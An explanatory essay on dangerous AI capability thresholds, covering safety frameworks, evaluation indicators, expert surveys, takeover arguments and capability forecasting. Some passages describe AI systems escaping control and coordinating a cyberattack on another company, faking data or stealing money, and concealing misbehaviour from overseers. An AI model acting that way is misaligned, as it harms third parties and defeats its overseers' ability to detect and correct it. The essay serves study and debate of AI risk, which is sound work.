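# Whether Dangerous AI Capability Thresholds Can Be Identified in Advance, and How Competition Between Developers Affects Them

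## What a dangerous capability threshold is

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI system could cause catastrophic harm or enable a person to cause it. The term comes from debates about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, many of these companies have published documents that name such levels and commit the company to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, if its models reach them. Sceptics doubt that anyone can know beforehand at what level the danger begins. Some add that competing companies will keep developing more capable models until one of them passes a dangerous threshold.

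A capability is something a system can do, such as translating a contract, finding a flaw in a program or working out why a cell culture died. Developers train a model on large amounts of data and then test it to learn what it can do, rather than building in each capability separately. A capability counts as dangerous if it could cause or enable very large harm, though the same capability often has good uses too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop medicines and might also help terrorists develop toxins. The dangers that companies most often plan for are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company documents by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

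### Three meanings of one word

People use "threshold" for three different things. The actual threshold is the level of capability at which catastrophic harm becomes possible or likely, whether or not anyone knows what that level is. A written threshold is a level that developers or lawmakers set in advance as the trigger for stronger safeguards or a halt. An indicator is something measurable, such as a test score, used as a proxy for a threshold.

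Take biological weapons as an example. A person with no laboratory training who wants to make and release a dangerous pathogen currently lacks the knowledge, laboratory and materials to do so, and his experiments fail. With enough help from an AI model, people like him would begin to succeed. The actual threshold is the level of capability at which that happens, and nobody has observed it. It also depends on conditions outside the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk varies with the number of malicious people, their skill and willingness, and how well society has prepared. Even if no model changed, better screening of DNA orders would raise the actual threshold, and cheaper laboratory equipment would lower it.

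A written threshold is a sentence in a company document. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers a model that can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the novice could get anyway, and OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's wording, as METR recorded it in December 2025, covers a model that could "significantly help" people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and deploy such weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers themselves, found slight variations on this idea in six companies' frameworks. Its report, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), calls the shared idea "non-expert uplift", where uplift is the extra ability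 a person gains from the model.

The companies agree only loosely, because each describes the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what these words mean. The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. A company that compares each new model with whatever is already available may find only a small increase each time, even as the total help available keeps growing. Using a fixed past year as the baseline avoids this, though the Forum thinks a fixed year may prove too rigid in the long run.

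OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one indicator, a test called TroubleshootingBench. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out laboratory procedures they had used, then introduce realistic mistakes and describe the failed result. The model has to find what went wrong. The test has 156 questions on 52 procedures, none of them available online. Twelve other experts also took the test, and OpenAI set its "indicative threshold" at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, which is roughly the third-best score. Astra, the company's flagship model, exceeded this threshold with a score of 48.44%.

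Astra passed the indicator, which shows that it can diagnose failed experiments from written accounts better than most of a dozen specialists. It doesn't show whether a novice could now make a weapon. The written threshold concerns what an untrained person achieves with the model's help, and the actual threshold concerns whether the attack works. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not overcome the need for a laboratory and dangerous materials, and that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. A low score can also mislead, because troubleshooting is only one of the obstacles, and a model that did badly at it might still help someone acquire materials or plan a release.

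Scores above the expert baseline are no longer rare. The Virology Capabilities Test asks 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories. In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave it to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test (though many experts answer only some of the questions). Astra later scored 57.8%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that even an open model for computer code scored roughly level with the expert baseline. An indicator that so many models pass is no longer useful for distinguishing between them, and OpenAI is considering whether to retire TroubleshootingBench for that reason.

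OpenAI could at least base that number on human scores. Its next level up, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could itself carry out the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment. One indicator for this level is how well the model predicts the way mutations change the behaviour of a human protein called SHP2. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60, where 1 is perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and described the choice as difficult and preliminary. Astra scored 0.40, well below the threshold, but no model is known to have reached the Critical level, so nobody can check against a real case whether 0.60 is the right number.

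### Capability, risk and computing power

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit on how much risk is acceptable, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries use risk thresholds. American aviation rules limit the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

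A risk threshold concerns what people actually worry about, but the risk can be hard to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that society will tolerate an increase of at most one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, and that 100 people a year would attempt one with a model's help. The threshold would then allow the model to raise each person's chance of success by about one in a million. No realistic experiment with volunteers could detect a change that small. If 1,000 people would try, the permitted change would be ten times smaller.

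Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company should first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. It should then base day-to-day decisions mainly on the capability threshold. In 2024 they found that companies did only part of this. Developers asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but mostly left out how likely the harm was. They note that this can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be, for instance where malicious people cannot get access to the model. When the potential harm is catastrophic, a threshold that is too strict is less worrying than one that is too lenient.

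A third approach uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which developers can estimate before training starts. More compute has tended to bring more capability, and more capability brings more risk, so compute is an indirect measure of risk. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". A United States executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), objects that better training methods can yield high-risk systems with less compute than people once thought necessary, so a compute threshold can miss small dangerous models while making evaluators spend time on large harmless ones. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which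 models deserve a closer look.

Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and are easier to measure than risk. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capabilities alone leave out how people will use a system after its release. The level of capability that is actually dangerous changes as attackers, defences and access to the model change, even if the written threshold stays the same.

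### How a safety framework works

Companies set out their capability thresholds, and what they will do at each one, in a published document called a safety framework. The framework begins with a threat model, which is a plausible path from an AI system to catastrophe. In the biological case, for example, a novice might overcome repeated laboratory failures because an AI model explains each one. The developer works out what an AI model would need to be able to do to make that path possible, and writes this down as a threshold.

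The company then tests its models, typically before release and at intervals during and after training. A fair test requires elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. If a model reaches the threshold, the framework calls for safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy and run. Others limit misuse by people with legitimate access, for example through filters and restrictions on who may use which functions. Finally, if adequate safeguards are not ready, the company stops deployment and, under some frameworks, development too.

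OpenAI has two levels, and requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model at High and during development for a model at Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry. This wording doesn't establish that the models have reached High, because a company can apply a level's safeguards without having shown that a model has reached it.

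Of the twelve frameworks that METR examined in December 2025, some of which the companies have since revised, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Seven included a commitment on elicitation. The other five companies had made no stated commitment to draw out a model's full ability before concluding that it falls short of a threshold.

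Vague wording is a more basic weakness. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, collects criticism from several researchers that the written thresholds are too loosely defined to work as triggers. Reasonable observers could disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework, and Anthropic had not yet finished defining its highest levels. If the wording permits several readings, a company may choose among them after it has seen the test results, when a strict reading would block a product launch. Pistillo proposes that all developers use a standard list of the simpler abilities that precede a dangerous one.

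### From company policy to law

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and four more have joined since. The companies could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or in other ways. Pistillo recounts that the deadline for publishing the frameworks was the Paris summit of February 2025, and that seventeen Chinese developers made comparable voluntary commitments.

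By 2026, capability thresholds had entered the law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice accompanying the AI Act agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Under both the Californian law and the European code, developers decide where to set these thresholds, though European legislators set a compute threshold themselves.

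### What experts want from thresholds

Many experts would not leave that decision to developers. In the autumn of 2024, researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD invited 379 specialists in AI and AI policy to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those invited, 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*).

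| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Developers should pause if a model crosses a "red line" | 1.27 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Developers should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
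| Some thresholds should rest on training compute | 0.28 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The survey defined a "red line" as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. Respondents were more willing to support a pause at a red line than at an ordinary capability threshold. Whether to use capability thresholds to decide on pauses at all was one of the most divisive questions, though respondents disagreed most about compute. No respondents supported a strict rule on risk, which Schuett and colleagues attribute to distrust of current methods for estimating risk.

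Private-sector respondents agreed less than everyone else that the limits of present tests make capability thresholds hard to set (an average of 0.67, against 1.46), and that a company should notify an independent public body when it crosses one (0.50 against 1.33). This comparison is uncertain because the private-sector group may have numbered only a dozen or so, judging by its published averages, which are all multiples of one-twelfth. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its design may have implied that they are.

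Respondents agreed that thresholds need a justification (1.42) but were much less sure what would count as one. For risk thresholds, they gave only mild support (around 0.6 each) to expert opinion, the practice of other industries and cost-benefit analysis.

A written threshold protects people only if it is far enough below the actual one that a company can notice a model approaching the actual threshold and still have time to act. Engineers call this distance a safety margin, and they usually set it from a known point of failure. For example, they load a beam until it breaks, then permit a fraction of that load. Nobody has observed the actual threshold for a dangerous AI capability, so it is an open question whether developers can set a written threshold safely below it.

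## The argument that the threshold will be found only by crossing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can find the most dangerous level of AI capability the way engineers find a beam's breaking load, because the test would kill the people running it and everyone else. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, and he and Soares made their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They worry about superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Put together from the book and its companion website, their reasoning about thresholds runs as follows:

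1. There is a level of capability beyond which nobody can undo a failure.
2. Nobody can know beforehand where that level lies.
3. Each step short of that level pays whoever takes it.
4. Several developers are able to take the next step.
5. So one of them will probably cross the level without knowing it.

The situation resembles a ladder that several people are climbing in the dark. Each rung pays more than the one below, and one rung, which feels like all the others, kills everybody, including those who stayed on the ground. A climber who stops gives up the money on the next rung and is no safer if the others keep going. Yudkowsky and Soares also use the image of a minefield. In a passage that Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes, they write that it isn't worth "taking extra steps into the AI minefield" and guessing each time that the step won't be fatal. (Steven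 Adler is a former OpenAI employee who has worked on AI safety for nearly a decade.)

This conclusion is narrower than the claim in the book's title. Soares writes in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that everyone will most likely die if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. People who think humanity's odds are much better can still accept all five steps. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that stress-tests models at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

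An AI system that could defeat humanity might never try, so crossing the threshold unnoticed wouldn't by itself cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore also depends on the claim that developers can't reliably give such a system the goals they intend. MIRI's *The Problem* defends that claim by arguing that developers "grow" models through training instead of designing them, and have no method for checking that a model has acquired a particular goal.

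### One line, several lines or a slope

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the level in the first premise as a gap between "before" and "after". Before, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop its developers from changing its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried, so whatever keeps it from trying must already work. Developers can test their methods only on systems before the gap, but the methods must work the first time they are used on a system after it. MIRI calls this the "first critical try".

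Tests on weaker systems don't measure what a system does once it has a real opportunity to take control. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares this problem to King Lear's. While he was still king, Lear had to judge how his daughters would behave once they had power over him.

The definition of "before" and "after" combines two abilities, escaping developers and killing everyone, but an AI system might have the first without the second. Adler reports that the writer Timothy B. Lee, a sceptic about catastrophic risk, fully expects an AI system to copy itself out of a laboratory at some point, spread across the internet like a virus and do significant damage. Lee doubts that greater intelligence would let it exterminate people. If he is right, people could lose the ability to switch a system off well before it became able to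 destroy them, if it ever did.

The dangers in company frameworks add more levels. A model could become useful to novices making biological weapons before it could automate AI research, or the other way round. A biological attack might kill enormous numbers of people, but survivors could try to prevent another by restricting access to such models and screening DNA orders more strictly. The premise that nobody can undo a failure therefore fits a loss of control over AI much better than it fits most misuse by people. The minefield is the better comparison here because it has many mines, which can differ in size.

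There may also be no sharp threshold. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but otherwise very similar, with no extra part for intelligence. Someone who could examine only the brains, at every size in between, would struggle to say how large they must be for a society to put people on the moon.

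The comparison shows that a smooth increase in ability can make an enormous difference at some point, and that measuring the ability doesn't reveal where that point is. It gives much less support to the idea of a sudden crossing. People with modern brains lived for many thousands of years before any of them went to the moon, and nobody could identify the generation in which the trip became possible.

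Another reason Yudkowsky and Soares expect suddenness is that they think there is a decent chance that AI development will get out of control once AI systems can automate all of AI research, and that this could happen quietly inside a laboratory. MIRI also cites the board game Go, where AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within a year. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. It's uncertain how many dangerous abilities resemble Go, but if some do, a developer could go from well below a threshold to well above it in one step.

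Daniel Kokotajlo defines the crossing differently. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he dates a takeover from the point of no return, the day when people working to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it significantly. This could come years before anyone deploys a superhuman system. He also allows that people might lose their influence gradually over several years, and that the process may have already begun.

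The argument still applies in a different form if the danger grows gradually instead of appearing at a sharp threshold. The first premise becomes a claim that the chance of an irreversible failure rises with capability, at a rate nobody knows. Developers then take on an unknown amount of extra risk with each model, and no single step counts as the crossing. They have more room to learn along the way than they would with a sharp threshold, but no obvious point at which to stop.

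In his essay, Karnofsky imagines how this might happen. Companies notice that their AI systems fake data or steal money to get better results, so they train them not to, and incidents become rarer. One researcher takes this as proof that the training works and wants to build a model ten times as big. A colleague replies that the systems may simply have become better at avoiding detection. Neither can identify a threshold, and the first researcher is mostly worried that a competitor will get to market before them.

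The incidents of 2026 fit a gradual increase in danger better than a sudden one. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reports that in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their abilities. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in lectures published by 80,000 Hours as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. In his view, the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely.

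People regained control after the first serious loss of it, which counts against the strictest reading of the first premise. The recovery doesn't show how much more capable the agents could have been before recovery became impossible, and people still disagree about whether milder failures would come before a fatal one.

### A threshold that moves

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He disagrees with people who imagined that building AI was like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well anyone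 can see what is going on inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. AI can also help defend against badly built AI. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

Some of these measures change the capability level at which disaster is possible, and others change how likely it is at a given level. An AI system needs more skill to break into software with fewer security flaws. Careful training makes the system less likely to misuse its abilities without changing them. Yudkowsky and Soares define their line by what a system could do if it tried, so it moves with better defences but not with better training. Better training would instead count against their further claim that developers can't give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

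Developers have tried to raise the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, write that by March 2026 Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack at the level of a nation state. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, which they describe as an attempt to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. If defenders can fix enough software before attackers have similar models, the same level of hacking skill will do less damage.

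A moving threshold is harder to locate than a fixed one. To know how close its model is to the threshold, a developer has to measure both the model and the world's defences, which depend on thousands of other organisations. The threshold can also fall, for instance if a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards.

A developer might plan to detect a badly aligned system early and switch it off before it can escape. Adler notes that this plan would then itself have to work on the first try. He is torn, because it seems to him that such a scheme should add some protection, but he wouldn't want to bet on it with so much at stake.

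Amodei's objection and the reply to it are compatible. An engineer who thickens a beam makes it less likely to break, even if nobody has measured its breaking load, but he still doesn't know how much more weight he can safely put on it. Similarly, Amodei is right that the probability of disaster isn't fixed, so the argument's conclusion isn't inevitable. But his objection doesn't give developers a way to know whether their safeguards are improving as fast as their models.

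Amodei himself concludes that the industry should slow down at what he calls the most treacherous stretch, with speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though he considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Christiano also believes that choices matter, but he is much less confident about the outcome. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Neither man's estimate is based on a measurement, and Amodei has a commercial interest in the belief that a careful company can keep developing AI.

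### Why developers take the next step

Amodei accepts much of the argument's reasoning about competition. He describes a world with "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and calls the commercial race to the bottom very real. Mother Jones reports that in July 2026 many industry leaders asked for government action and international collaboration because they feared that rival companies and countries would otherwise have an incentive to race into deeply dangerous territory.

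Yudkowsky and Soares explain the incentive for individuals in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page on the book's website. An OpenAI researcher who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may also think that resigning would change nothing, since OpenAI would continue without him, and Google would continue if OpenAI closed. If he stays, he earns a very large salary and perhaps some fame. Elon Musk reasoned similarly in 2025, saying that AI was happening whether or not he took part and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

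Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think this kind of explanation is overstated. They put more weight on optimism and on getting used to danger. Engineers have often harmed themselves with their own inventions. The rocket pioneer Max Valier, for example, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. Bridge engineers aim for a chance of serious structural failure below one in 100,000 over fifty years, whereas Amodei has said the chance of something going catastrophically wrong with AI, on the scale of human civilisation, might be between 10 and 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such figures don't feel real to many of the people who quote them.

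The premise should therefore be that each step seems beneficial to the developer taking it, not that it is beneficial. Why it seems beneficial affects what might persuade the developer to stop. An over-optimistic developer might stop if shown convincing evidence of danger. A developer that already believes in the danger, but continues because of its rivals, would need some assurance that they would stop too.

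According to Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, some developers also make a technical argument for building dangerous AI, that nobody can learn to make it safe without building it first. OpenAI accordingly releases each model and learns from its problems, which the article likens to getting as close as possible to a cliff edge to see what the jump looks like. This is a reasonable way to learn about failures that people can repair, but if a failure is irreparable, developers would find the threshold only by crossing it.

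The best counter-evidence on incentives comes from Amodei, who says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He adds that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice and tell its rivals so, the rivals become much more interested in that practice. If this is accurate, a profitable step isn't always worth taking. But this is a company's account of its own conduct, and Amodei concedes that Anthropic has more influence over others when it leads and that its leading also speeds up the field.

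### Three meanings of "cannot be known"

The premise that nobody can know where the threshold lies could mean that its location is unknowable in principle, that current science can't find it, or that decision-makers won't know it in time.

Little of MIRI's case depends on the threshold being unknowable in principle. Adler contrasts AI with nuclear physics, where scientists know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction will grow out of control. A pile of uranium just below that rate doesn't look dangerous, and people could find the limit only because they had a theory of what happens inside the pile. MIRI expects that developers could in principle build AI whose behaviour they can predict and whose early warning signs they can spot, but it regards this as a long-term hope and not a realistic prospect for systems built soon.

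In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the arrival date of dangerous AI a "hard call" and compare it to that of nuclear weapons. Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he couldn't have said that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Not knowing the date is different from not knowing what level is dangerous, however. Physicists could work out the condition for a chain reaction without knowing what year anyone would achieve it, but nobody has a comparable condition for AI.

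The claim about present science has more evidence. MIRI says that companies have little ability to predict the capabilities of the next generation of models. MIRI's Rob Bensinger told the Los Angeles Times that developers know what data they put into an AI system but have very little ability to understand and control the goals it ends up with. Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca that five years earlier, people had thought AI able to converse as it does today was 20 years away.

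Mythos is a more recent case, if Yudkowsky and colleagues are right that Anthropic "stumbled upon" its hacking ability. All of these judgments come from people who want AI development to stop. A few surprises don't prove that forecasts are worthless, and better research could make it possible to find the threshold before crossing it.

Even if researchers could locate the threshold, the people in charge might learn of it too late. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes of AI agents within OpenAI to May 2026, and the agents' attacks on other companies to July. OpenAI gave a partial public account at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Governments and rival developers could not have used that information for decisions they had to make in June. Kokotajlo's point of no return adds to the problem, because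 people need the information while they can still act on it, and their last chance to act may pass without any visible disaster.

The argument requires only that the people who decide don't know in time that they are crossing the threshold, so showing that the threshold is knowable in principle doesn't answer it. But this weaker premise also leaves more ways to address the problem. If nobody could ever know where the danger begins, research on it would be pointless. If present science is too immature, slowing down would give it time to improve. If the information exists but reaches the wrong people, companies could report incidents faster or give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do.

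The argument also requires that developers can't tell whether the threshold is still some distance away, which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows exactly where it is. A walker in fog can avoid a cliff without knowing where its edge is if he knows that it's at least a mile away. People have survived every model so far, which suggests that existing levels of capability are survivable, unless some harm is delayed. Before each new model, developers need to show that it won't reach the threshold. They can do this without locating the threshold if the steps between models are small enough and they have good evidence of a safety margin.

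### The criticism of safety frameworks

Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that safety frameworks don't provide that evidence, though they are supposed to. MIRI published the essay as the three authors' own opinion. They examined documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between December 2023 and March 2025. They judged each company as one would judge someone crossing a minefield, by whether it avoids the dangers it can detect, is getting better at detecting them, and keeps clear of those it can't yet detect. Most of the companies tried to avoid dangers they knew about, and some did research that could reveal others, but the authors found almost no provision for dangers that a company hasn't thought of.

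Collman and colleagues find overconfidence in the companies' wording. Anthropic wrote that its baseline safeguards "are appropriate" for its current models, and Collman and colleagues add the words "we believe" to show what the company had grounds to claim. Meta wrote that its thresholds prompt particular measures, but a threshold can prompt them only once a test indicates that a model has reached it, and tests can miss capabilities. A test gives a lower bound on a model's capability, because later users or further training may get more out of the model. A company that reads the result as an upper bound is treating the failure to find a capability as evidence that rules it out.

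Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI could be a risk, but left it out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the ability well enough. In the same document, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat outside its tests posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that a company could justify leaving persuasion out by showing that the risk is below some stated percentage, but not by saying it doesn't understand the risk. They also object that Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause in training.

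They want companies to estimate the total risk of going ahead, including the chance that they have overlooked a dangerous capability or failed to detect one, and to state how much risk they would accept. They argue that mature industries do this, and say that NASA, for example, often publishes estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure along with the level at which it would halt. None of the five frameworks had a process for producing such numbers.

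Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the criticism may not apply to the current versions. It would also be difficult to address. NASA can estimate how often a valve fails by testing valves, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance of another. If developers put a number on dangers that nobody has thought of, people could mistake a guess for a measurement.

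Collman and colleagues accept that the number might be a guess, and say that the estimate should be highly uncertain when understanding is poor. Such an estimate would still be useful. If a company could say only that its next model had between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe, investors and governments would learn that it had no good evidence of a safety margin. To narrow that range before committing to the model, the company would have to predict what the model will be able to do.

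## Whether capabilities can be forecast before a model is trained

Before training a new model, developers can forecast how well it will predict text, sometimes to within one percent. Forecasting what the model will be able to do is much harder. It is hardest for abilities that existing models lack, including any dangerous capability that no model has yet reached.

A language model works through text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is its average error at this task, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Researchers train a series of small models, plot their losses against the compute they used, and fit a curve called a scaling law, which they extend to larger models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this form:

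L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and the constants a, b and c come from the small models. Because b is negative, the loss falls as compute grows, but it never falls below c, since nobody could predict every word of a text. If b were −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the remaining loss above c.

OpenAI fitted this curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it predicted GPT-4's final loss closely. The company made the prediction shortly after training began, without looking at partial results. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to small training runs for models of particle-physics data, then trained five larger models, using up to 113 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst.

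Loss is this regular partly because it averages over many tokens, and any one skill affects only a few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum. A model that can't add has to guess among ten digits. If it learns to add perfectly, its loss on those tokens falls by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), but its average loss falls by only 0.00023, which is too little to see on a graph. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes a similar objection to forecasting from average loss, and adds that some abilities level off or get worse as loss falls.

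### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that large models had and smaller ones lacked. It calls these abilities "emergent" and concludes that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, models in the GPT-3 family scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at 68 billion parameters, using about five times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Wei and colleagues note that better training data can lower the scale at which an ability appears.

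A model's failure on a test can mislead experts about what larger models will be able to do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and about eight times as much compute. If the ability had been dangerous, a developer who accepted the earlier explanation would have expected the larger model to be safe.

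*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced much of this suddenness to how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are correct |
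|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a quarter across the table, while success on whole answers rises eightfold. At accuracies per token lower than the top row's, the ability can seem entirely absent. A model that gets half its tokens right will get about one whole answer in 1,000 right, so it will probably score zero on a 100-question test.

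Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, scores on the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original marking. They also found that over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

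This result makes forecasting more promising. While the final score is still zero, a developer can track a finer measure, such as accuracy per token, and extrapolate it to predict when the model will start getting whole answers right. Wei and colleagues had noticed that loss on six of their tasks improved before the scores did, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would jump.

But harm may be all-or-nothing. A program written to break into a computer either works or doesn't, and a cell culture may still die if nine steps out of ten are correct. For those dangers, the right-hand column of the table is the relevant one, and it magnifies errors in the forecast. If a developer predicts an accuracy per token of 0.95, give or take 0.03, the chance of a completely correct answer could be anywhere from 43% to 82%. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula is only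 approximate, because real errors aren't independent.

Some jumps also remain when researchers use finer scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored two large sets of exam questions by the probability that a model assigned to the right answer. Performance still improved abruptly once the model's loss fell below a certain level. This helps with an ability that some model already has, because developers can look up the loss at which it appeared, but no such figure exists for an ability that no model has shown.

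Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. Developers start training from random numbers, which depend on a setting called the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their seeds and found that they split into separate groups, some succeeding at a task and others failing, even on a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes. It found that abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for a given task. It also cites earlier work which found that larger models succeed with more of their seeds.

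If the same is true of the largest models, the best possible forecast would be a probability that the next model will have a given ability. But the models in the 2026 experiment had at most 410 million parameters, and no developer is going to train a frontier model ten times to test this.

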